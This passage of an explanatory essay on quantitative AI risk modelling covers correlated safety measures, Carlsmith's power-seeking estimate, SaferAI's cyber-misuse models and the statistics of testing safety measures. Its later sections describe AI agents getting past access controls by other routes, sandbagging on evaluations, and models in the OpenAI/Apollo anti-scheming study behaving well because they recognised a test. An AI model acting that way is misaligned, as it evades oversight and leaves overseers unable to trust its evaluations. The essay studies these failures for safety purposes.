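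The bypass path also makes the result depend on the 5% chance that an unstopped plan ends in catastrophe, a figure hardly anyone can estimate. Without the bypass path, this figure cancels out when we compare the risk before and after training, so the reduction is 12.5% whether the chance is 5% or 0.5%. With the bypass path held at 0.0005, lowering the chance from 5% to 2.5% shrinks the reduction in total risk from 8% to about 6%.

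The cancellation is still useful for ranking measures that act on the same route. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models could give very different estimates of the expected damage and still lead to the same choice of intervention, and that for decisions this agreement may matter more than absolute accuracy. They also suggest using different models for different questions. Deciding whether a system has crossed a risk threshold requires a model that is clear near the threshold, while comparing safety measures requires one that gets the causal pathways right.

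### Which number to work on

Reliability engineers have standard ways to find the parts of a model that matter most. *Birnbaum importance*, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the rate at which the total risk R changes when one probability *p* changes and the others stay fixed. *Risk reduction worth* is the current risk divided by what the risk would be if that event never happened:

Birnbaum importance = ∂R / ∂p

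Risk reduction worth = R / R(with p = 0)

For the invented developer before the training, with the bypass path included:

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open plan | 0.08 | 0.0025 | 1.15 |
| Concealed plan | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.14 |
| Company doesn't stop an open plan | 0.05 | 0.004 | 1.15 |
| Company doesn't stop a concealed plan | 0.80 | 0.001 | 2.14 |
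| Unstopped plan leads to catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

The two measures can rank failures differently. Failing to stop a concealed plan has the lowest Birnbaum importance in the table, though eliminating that failure would more than halve the risk. This is because Birnbaum importance compares equal changes in probability. Cutting the 2% chance of a concealed plan by one percentage point halves the risk from such plans, while cutting the 80% chance of missing them by the same amount hardly reduces it.

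Risk reduction worth can be used to calculate the most that a measure against one failure could reduce the total risk. A value of 1.15 for open plans means that even perfect training against them would cut the total risk by only 13%, which a developer can calculate before paying for the training. A better monitor that halved the chance of missing a concealed plan, from 0.80 to 0.40, would cut the total by 27%. Neither figure accounts for what a measure would cost or whether anyone knows how to build it. Both calculations also change one probability at a time, which is misleading when a single fault affects several.

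### Measures that fail together

Developers often rely on *defence in depth*, which means stacking several safety measures so that each can catch what the others miss. Dung and Mai consider the best and worst cases for ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as a single technique.

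The *beta-factor model*, which nuclear engineers use for duplicated equipment, covers the cases in between. Let each measure fail with probability *q*, and let β be the fraction of those failures that come from a common cause and so disable every measure at once. For two measures:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With *q* at 10%, two independent measures (β = 0) fail together 1% of the time. If half of the failures share a cause, both measures fail about 5% of the time (5% + 0.25%). A third measure of the same kind then helps very little, because the shared 5% remains. Even if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, ten measures fail together about once in a thousand cases, ten million times as often as if they were independent.

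A less reliable measure can therefore be more useful than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons than the measures already in place. Suppose the developer already has one measure that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second with the same failure rate and a β of one half gives a joint failure rate of about 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, gives 3%.

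Nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of pumps and valves that failed together, but no comparable records exist for AI safety measures. Dung and Mai instead compare seven alignment techniques by theoretical argument, asking which of seven conditions might defeat each one. These conditions, which they call "failure modes" in a different sense from the engineering one, include early deceptive alignment, collusion between AI systems, and very large or sudden gains in capability.

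Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train their models: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these three techniques share five of the seven conditions. For instance, all three depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if a system generalises dangerously from its alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations similar to those in training.

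Other pairs of techniques, such as AI debate and representation engineering, share fewer failure modes. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Dung and Mai think debate could expose deceptive alignment, a condition that might defeat representation engineering. They also expect representation engineering to withstand most of the conditions that might defeat debate. Only dangerous generalisation, of the conditions they list, clearly threatens both. They add that nobody has yet shown debate working in a highly capable general system, so it is unclear whether a developer could combine the two.

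None of this gives a value for β. Two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition even if it is very unlikely or would defeat only one of them in practice. The analysis is also unsettled in places. For iterated distillation and amplification, Dung and Mai's table rules out deceptive alignment and collusion as problems, but their text says that the AI systems involved may be prone to both. The comparison is most useful as a list of common causes that a model builder can include instead of assuming that the measures are independent.

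### Could preventing failures make things worse?

So far, a failure prevented has been a good thing, or at worst a useless one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it may be actively harmful. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her to climb higher first, so the decent thing is to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

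- A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

A small calculation shows that the reasoning can work. Let the chance of a first failure be *q* in every year that AI has not yet failed, and let the damage from a failure be D in the first year and *g* times larger each year after that. The expected damage from the first failure is:

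qD + (1 − q)q × gD + (1 − q)²q × g²D + … = qD / [1 − (1 − q)g]

This holds as long as (1 − *q*)*g* is less than 1. If the damage grows by half each year and *q* is 50%, the expected damage is 2D. A safety measure that reduces *q* to 40% makes failure less likely in each year but doubles the expected damage to 4D. A model of acute risk that covered only the first year would show the expected damage falling by a fifth.

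The result depends heavily on the damage growing without limit. If the damage stops growing after two years, because by then a failure kills everyone, the same measure raises the expected damage only from about 1.44D to 1.57D. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until AI reaches it. But they doubt there is a maximum, since an AI could do things worse than killing everyone.

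The first premise is the most vulnerable. If the yearly chance of failure stays constant, failure is eventually certain, however small that chance is. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the probability that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. The disagreement is over whether safety can keep improving fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues think it can't, because every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and physical devices, and because near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. They also argue that if powerful AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, random fluctuations will eventually make the danger greater than the protection. These are reasons for pessimism, but they fall well short of certainty. In a later reply to critics of a related paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their challenges to alignment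 lower its chance of success without proving that it will fail.

The argument also depends on counting only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will kill 15 times as many people, but we will still have saved 2,000 lives. By the same logic, if AI development will continue after a small disaster, allowing that disaster gains us nothing. They reply that we can't be sure the later disasters will happen, and that an early one might prompt precautions that prevent them. That is possible, but the argument then depends on how people respond to accidents, and a modeler would need evidence for that.

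There is a real danger that someone might misuse that claim to argue that developers should let accidents happen in order to frighten governments into acting. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reject this argument and say that nothing in their proposal supports causing or allowing accidents. They favour preparing to turn an accident into better policy if one occurs.

The third premise is false for some measures and doubtful for others. One LessWrong reader, who had skimmed the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, objected that it overlooks the measure many safety advocates most want, a pause or halt in development. A pause is unlike chalk because it keeps AI less powerful, and the paper mentions bans on some research as a possible consequence of its argument. Another reader pointed out that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If they would build more powerful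 systems anyway, withholding the safety measure doesn't keep AI less powerful.

Measures that limit the damage are a separate case. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea even if the climber gets higher, because she could grab them as she fell. But they warn that such measures can also change when failures happen. Suppose a failure would do 3 units of damage in the first year, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. A failure that is certain to come in the second year does 9 units of damage. If a measure makes it equally likely to come in the first or the third year instead, the average date stays the same but the expected damage rises to 15 units.

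As a general case against safety work, the argument requires too much certainty about failure and about what safety measures do, but it does identify an effect that a one-year model leaves out. If training leads the hypothetical developer to give its agents more power next year, the model's builder should estimate next year's risk with and without the training, as well as this year's reduction.

### Wider use

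A measure can have a similar effect within the year, because people use a product more when they trust it. Suppose the training halves the rate of harmful plans per task, and the developer responds by giving the agents three times as many tasks. The expected number of harmful plans is then:

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the original number

The risk has risen by half. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful plan during the year goes from 10% to nearly 15%. The result is worse if the training removes only open plans. Each task is then only 12.5% less risky by this route, so tripling the tasks makes the risk about 2.6 times what it was, and any growth in use beyond 14% cancels the benefit.

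Extra use counts against the training only if the training caused it. If the developer would have doubled the number of tasks anyway, we should compare 1.5 expected plans with 2, so the training has reduced the expected number by a quarter. We can't infer the effect of this intervention just by observing that use and failures both grew after it, because we also need to know what would have happened without it.

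Something like this pattern has appeared in practice. In its 2026 risk report on the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released, but also as more capable than any earlier model and used more autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic also thought the model carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because people will follow a good guide onto harder climbs. We can't determine from this comparison how much of the extra autonomy came from better alignment and how much from greater skill, or therefore whether the alignment work itself raised the risk.

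A developer may also expand use because its evidence overstates the fall in risk. Suppose the invented company learns only of the harmful plans that it stops. Before the training, the chance that it stops one during the year is 0.08, and almost all the plans it stops are open. After the training, the chance is 0.0325. That is a fall of about 59%, while the risk by this route falls by only 12.5%. Managers who tripled the agents' work because of the company's records would be reasoning sensibly from misleading data.

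The LessWrong post *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes a broader version of this point. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while such a problem remains unsolved. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. On this view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

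Several readers doubted that leaders really wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies deploy regardless, solving a visible problem doesn't speed up deployment, and the offset disappears. The post also discusses a reply, which it attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve visible problems first to learn how to solve the hidden ones. A modeler could represent the first objection by making deployment depend less on visible failures, and the second by adding an arrow from today's research to later success against hidden problems.

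## Estimating the probabilities

In the invented example, we assumed that an unstopped plan has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Anyone modelling a real system has to estimate that number with hardly any records to use. Some analysts use their own judgement for each step. Others question panels of experts under strict rules and combine the answers by computer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of the first kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022). Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely it is that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would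 gain by having power over people.

Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021 with these probabilities, each of which assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
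| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one caused by a system somebody built out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the separate premises.

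The exact product is 5.1376%, but even its first digit is doubtful. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it, which may have influenced him in ways he can't correct for.

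The breakdown still helps locate disagreements. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, but this raises the total to only about 8%. Also raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 90% brings the total to 40%. Someone much more worried than Carlsmith was in 2021 must therefore disagree with him about more than how fast AI will improve.

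### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that arguments of this form tend to underestimate risk, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His MIRI colleague Nate Soares raised the objection in a review of Carlsmith's report. An analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. People hesitate to say that anything is 95% likely, and their underestimates compound when the steps are multiplied. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all six is 74%, but an analyst who cautiously puts each at 80% gets 26%.

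People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose an expert looks at the hypothetical developer's record with ordinary software faults and estimates a 5% chance that the developer fails to stop a seriously harmful plan. If the right figure for an agent pursuing such a plan is 20%, the estimate for the whole route is a quarter of what it should be.

Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, and accepts that his product is a lower bound because catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. But he points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Even if multiplication is prone to bias, a direct guess may be no better, and some events do require many conditions.

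The reluctance to use extreme numbers can also push an estimate up. If three steps each have a 1% chance, all three happen once in a million cases. An analyst who won't go below 5% for any step would overestimate the risk by a factor of at least 125. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the true probabilities are mostly large or mostly small. Carlsmith's critics at MIRI think most of the probabilities in his chain are large, so their complaint that his estimate is too low is partly a disagreement about AI.

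The most important precaution is to estimate each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and to spell out what we would have learned from them. Carlsmith does this for his fourth premise. He thinks the chance of very damaging power-seeking goes up a lot once we assume that safe systems are much harder to build and that people have strong incentives to build APS systems anyway.

Another check is to divide the argument differently. Carlsmith reduced it to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rephrased it as a list of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. The agreement is weak confirmation, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A more informative test would have one group estimate the steps and another estimate the outcome directly, without seeing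 each other's numbers.

If the two answers differ, we can work backwards to find out why. The invented route had probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.1%. Suppose a second analyst directly estimates the risk from this route at 1%. Raising all three probabilities by the same factor to match that estimate would make them about 22%, 43% and 11%. The analysts can then discuss whether a 43% chance of failing to stop the plan is believable. They may also discover that the second analyst was thinking of a bypass path.

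### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk management, replace the single analyst with a panel and a fixed procedure. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The categories they use for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so they keep a small number that are plausible and mostly have historical precedents.
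2. Divide each scenario into factors. For misuse of AI there are four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor, meaning its value when attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose the key risk indicators, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be for AI systems at several levels on the benchmark.
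6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer, and combine the distributions by simulation.

The four factors multiply:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

In one of their scenarios, a criminal gang attacks small companies with ransomware. The gang gets in through a flaw in software reachable from the internet, steals and encrypts the company's data, and demands payment. The probability of success is itself the product of probabilities for steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. We can illustrate the first step, getting into the network, with invented numbers.

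The modelers start with a baseline drawn from sources such as police reports, security companies' data and past cases. They might estimate, for example, that a gang without AI gets in 20% of the time. An expert then reviews the estimate. To test whether this review works, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

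Murray and colleagues then link the step to a benchmark, BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. They rank its tasks by difficulty and select five. For each one, they ask how likely a gang with full use of an AI system would be to get in if that task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. A controlled trial of people working with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but it would be expensive and soon out of date, while benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model.

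Each expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the truth lies between them. For one of the harder tasks, an expert might answer 30%, with a range from 22% to 45% and 80% confidence in that range. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, so that they can form a view before they hear anyone else's. They then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers alone.

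Now suppose there are 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year, that a gang which gets in completes the remaining steps 20% of the time, and that each success costs $500,000. The baseline is:

100 × 10 × (0.20 × 0.20) × $500,000 = $20 million a year

If AI raises an attacker's chance of getting in from 20% to 30%, the expected damage rises to $30 million. If it also increases the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by 20% each, and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage rises to about $48 million. None of these changes is large, but together they more than double the expected damage.

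### Why the computer has to draw random numbers

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would give the wrong answer, because people usually report the most likely value when asked for a best guess, and the average can be much higher. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The lowest and highest values here are the ends of the fitted distribution, which the software sets to match the expert's stated range and confidence. If the number of attackers is between 50 and 400 and is most likely 100, the average is about 142. The product of three independent quantities with distributions of that shape would average 2.8 times the product of their most likely values.

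*Monte Carlo simulation* uses the whole distribution. The computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies them to get one estimate of annual damage, and repeats this many times. The results show the average and how widely the estimates vary.

For each draw, Murray and colleagues take all the values from the same expert. This matters because an expert who expects many attacks may also expect more of them to succeed. Suppose one expert predicts 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another predicts 400 with a 40% success rate. They therefore expect 10 and 160 successful attacks, an average of 85. Averaging each factor before multiplying would give 250 attacks at 25%, or about 63 successes.

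Averaging the experts' estimates also gives a lot of weight to the most worried expert. If three experts put the chance that the invented developer fails to stop a harmful plan at 5%, 20% and 60%, the average is 28%, and the third expert's estimate accounts for 71% of it. That weight may be right, since the third expert may know something the others don't. But if a model reports only the average, readers can't tell that none of the experts believes it.

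The spread of results describes only the experts' uncertainty about the average annual damage, not how much the damage would vary from year to year. Suppose attacks cost $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average is about $110 million, but an expert who thinks about typical years would say $10 million. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks like this, and recommend modelling extreme events separately. That recommendation applies to all catastrophic AI risks, because they are risks of extreme events.

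### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compares the baseline with AI that matched the best benchmark results as of October 2025, and with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks used.

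Recruiting enough experts was difficult. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each person (ten factors at five levels of difficulty), and only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. The researchers therefore used human estimates of AI's effect only for that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had one expert check for implausible answers.

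In the models, the AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. The hypothetical system raised it further. In some scenarios the added risk came mostly from more attackers, while in others it came mostly from attacks becoming more likely to succeed or more damaging. A policy that addressed only one of these effects would miss much of the added risk in some scenarios.

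In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that some of the fall came from the shape of the language model's estimates. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has the distribution above, from 50 to 400 with a most likely value of 100 and an average of 142. The language model might then estimate that AI raises the most likely value to 110, with a range from 90 to 130. The average of this new distribution is 110, so the expected number of attackers falls by 22% even though the most likely value rises. Someone who saw only the final figure might conclude that AI protects large companies.

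Uncertainty grew with the capability of the AI in nearly all the scenarios. All four factors contributed similarly to it, so perfect information about any one of them would still leave the total very uncertain. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions. They still think specific figures are worth publishing, because other experts can then identify which ones they dispute.

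### Language models as estimators

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues could compare the human panel with the language model, which answered in the roles of five cybersecurity experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

Such differences compound, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. The actual gap was smaller, but the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could still be more than ten times the language model's. Since the language model supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues think those results may be systematically too low.

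The language model was also less consistent. It sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, though it had been told that this system could solve all the easier tasks too. The human experts avoided this as a group, perhaps because they saw all the tasks together. Individual experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

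The human experts became much less certain about extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which seems reasonable because nobody had observed such systems. The language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. Its five roles agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is poor evidence of accuracy because all five answers came from the same model. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which group was more accurate. It suggests that language models are a safer substitute for experts when estimating probabilities than when estimating quantities.

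### Defences as part of the model

The SaferAI cyber models give attackers better AI but don't include any new defences. Murray and colleagues leave these out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can get past a developer's safeguards against misuse, but note that a modeler could multiply the result by the probability of doing so.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a Bayesian network that represents the wider system in less operational detail. It includes defences as nodes, so the same calculation covers both sides. An invented phishing example shows the difference this makes. Suppose half of all companies have a modern email filter. A phishing campaign succeeds 2% of the time against those companies and 10% of the time against the rest, or 6% overall. AI then doubles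 both success rates, which raises the overall rate to 12%. But if the attacks lead more companies to install the filter, and its coverage reaches 90%, the rate becomes:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

A model without a node for the filter would show the risk doubling when it had actually fallen slightly. The node also lets a government calculate what it would gain by paying for filters. But someone now has to estimate how quickly companies will respond. Attackers will respond in turn, and a network without dates can't represent that exchange.

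Jackson and colleagues want to use such networks to set risk thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Companies' existing thresholds mostly concern capabilities. For example, the AI company Magic treats a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding new software vulnerabilities as one sign of critical capability. A threshold based on a network could instead be a probability, such as a 1% chance (an invented figure) that AI-assisted phishing causes more than $1 billion of additional damage in a year. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

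Such estimates need frequent updating. Jackson and colleagues describe two campaigns that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, though the criminal still directed much of the work. In the second, which Anthropic reported that November, AI carried out 80–90% of a Chinese state-sponsored group's tactical operations. An estimate of the number of capable attackers based on how many people had the necessary skills would have gone out of date within the year.

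The SaferAI models are better for finding the steps of an attack where AI helps most, while Jackson and colleagues' network is better for assessing whether society's defences are keeping up. A modeler could also combine them, for example by using the probability of a successful attack from a detailed scenario as one node in the wider network.

### Errors that go together

With either approach, the modeler has to decide which parameters vary together. Most current models skip this step and treat the parameters as independent, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their later workshop paper. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the average of the product is:

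E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. Suppose there will be either 100 or 300 attacks, with equal probability, and either 10% or 30% of them will succeed, also with equal probability. If the two are independent, the expected number of successes is 40. If the higher success rate always comes with the larger number of attacks, the expected number is 50, and the chance of the worst case, 90 successes, rises from 25% to 50%. A model that wrongly assumes independence can therefore get the average roughly right and still badly underestimate the probability of an extreme result.

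Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by making the factors depend on benchmark scores, so that better AI can raise several of them at once. Their model leaves out the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often. A modeler could add an arrow for this effect, or use a *copula*, a function that links distributions without changing any of them. Either way, someone has to estimate how strong the link is, usually without data.

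The most serious shared error may be in the tests themselves. Testers may not draw out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Every parameter that depends on the scores would then be too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests badly understate a system's abilities, and that the risk is ten times higher if they do. The expected risk is then:

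0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the model's estimate

Adding more scenarios wouldn't average out this error, because they all use the same scores. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure in testing would matter more than any other parameter in a model that included it. If so, a developer might learn more about its total risk by checking its tests than by refining the rest of the model.

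### When the totals disagree

One way to avoid relying on a single exact-looking total is to build several models, with different structures or different experts, and to see which conclusions they share. In this invented case, the figures are the annual damage that each of three measures would prevent:

| Measure | Model A (total damage $20 million) | Model B (total damage $300 million) |
|---|---|---|
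| Faster repair of software flaws | $8 million | $90 million |
| Training staff to recognise phishing | $5 million | $60 million |
| Better backups | $2 million | $45 million |

The totals differ by a factor of 15, but repairing flaws faster ranks first in both models. A company that can afford only one of these measures doesn't need to settle which total is right if they all cost the same. The total does matter to a company deciding whether to spend $30 million a year on faster repairs, because the spending is worthwhile only if Model B is closer to the truth. A developer also can't use a ranking of safety measures to show that its agents are safe enough to deploy, because that depends on the total too.

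Rankings can also change if the models disagree about how attacks happen. In a third model, most attackers might get in by phishing, and staff training would rank first. This disagreement would be more useful than a dispute about totals, because the company could examine recent attacks to find out which model is right. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same experts or benchmark.

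Historical data offers a more independent check, but Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, which makes it hard to test a model against past years. Records of software vulnerabilities usually don't indicate whether attackers used AI. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to find recent attacks made without it to serve as a baseline.

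Murray and colleagues hope to test their estimates by publishing predictions before the results of trials that compare attackers with and without AI. They also point to a prediction that each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks involving both theft and encryption once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies could check this from their own records. There are fewer opportunities to test estimates for loss of control, because it has no baseline without AI.

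## Testing whether a measure reduces a failure

The hypothetical developer believes that its new training halves the chance of a seriously harmful plan. Ideally, it would show that the training also halves the risk of catastrophe by this route, from 0.1% a year to 0.05%. To show this directly, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 similar companies with the training and 47,000 without it for a year. They would expect about 70 catastrophes during the study, but an irreversible loss of human control can presumably happen only once.

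Failures near the start of the pathway are much easier to study. An agent that tries to get past an access control in a sealed-off copy of the company's network does no harm, so researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times. They can also make failures common enough to count by choosing tasks that tempt agents more than ordinary work does, though the results may then not carry over.

### How many trials it takes

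Let p₁ be the failure rate without the measure and p₂ the rate with it. The number of trials needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a *significance level* of 5% and a *power* of 80%. With these, a measure that does nothing will appear to have an effect in one experiment out of 20, and a measure that works as well as expected will show a detectable effect in four out of five.

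For a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the formula gives about 432 trials per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, the formula gives about 47,000 trials per group. Researchers need to see roughly 45 failures in the untreated group to detect a halving, and it takes far more trials to see that many when failures are rare.

A test with no failures leaves more doubt than people tend to expect. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. After *n* clean trials, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes 297 scenarios in which models act as research agents inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. If a model went through each scenario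 once and sabotaged nothing, its rate of sabotage in such scenarios could still be as high as 1%.

The hypothetical developer's agents might carry out a million tasks a year. A 10% chance of at least one harmful plan during the year then corresponds to about one plan in ten million tasks. The developer would need about 30 million clean trials to show, from those trials alone, that the rate is no higher than that. After 3,000 clean trials, it could rule out only rates above one in a thousand, which would still allow a thousand harmful plans a year.

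All of this assumes the trials are independent. Twenty versions of a scenario that differ only in names and dates provide less information than 20 separate scenarios would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 versions of each scenario, if the correlation were 0.5, 400 trials would provide as much information as about 38 independent ones.

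Scoring errors also make a reduction harder to detect, especially when failures are rare. If an AI grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, a fall in the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% appears as a fall from 1.10% to 1.05%, and detecting it takes about 680,000 trials per group. UK AISI combines its AI graders with human review, which should catch some of these errors.

### Writing a claim that a test can refute

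"Our training makes agents safer" is compatible with almost any result. A testable claim has five parts, which the invented developer might fill in like this:

- **The measure:** extra training on examples of agents accepting a refusal, applied to the current version of the agent.
- **The failure:** after a control refuses access, the agent tries to reach the same machine another way during the same task.
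- **The setting:** contained copies of the company's real tasks, 435 for trained agents and 435 for untrained ones, with the same tools and time limits.
- **The expected effect:** a fall from 10% of tasks to 5%.
- **The refuting result:** a 95% confidence interval that excludes a fall of five percentage points or more.

If both groups fail on 10% of tasks, the interval runs from a rise of about four points to a fall of the same size, which refutes the claim. If the trained agents fail on 8%, the interval runs from a rise of about two points to a fall of about six. That range includes both no effect and the promised effect, so the result is inconclusive and the developer needs more trials.

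Writing the claim in advance stops the developer from measuring ten failures and reporting only one that happened to improve. The claim should also name the failures that must not become more common or make up most of the remaining failures, since training can remove openly stated plans and leave concealed ones.

### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. They gave OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini written rules against deception and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. On tasks unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

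By the formula above, fewer than 60 trials per group would be enough to detect the fall for o3, so chance is not the main worry. A more serious problem is that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they recognised a test.

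An invented case shows how far this could mislead. Here the agent never fails when it recognises a test, and the training teaches it only to recognise more of them:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests the agent recognises | 20% | 84% |
| Failure rate in recognised tests | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate in unrecognised tests | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Failure rate the researchers measure | 10% | 2% |

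The training cuts the measured failure rate by four fifths, but the agent's failure rate in real work, where it has no test to recognise, stays at 12.5%.

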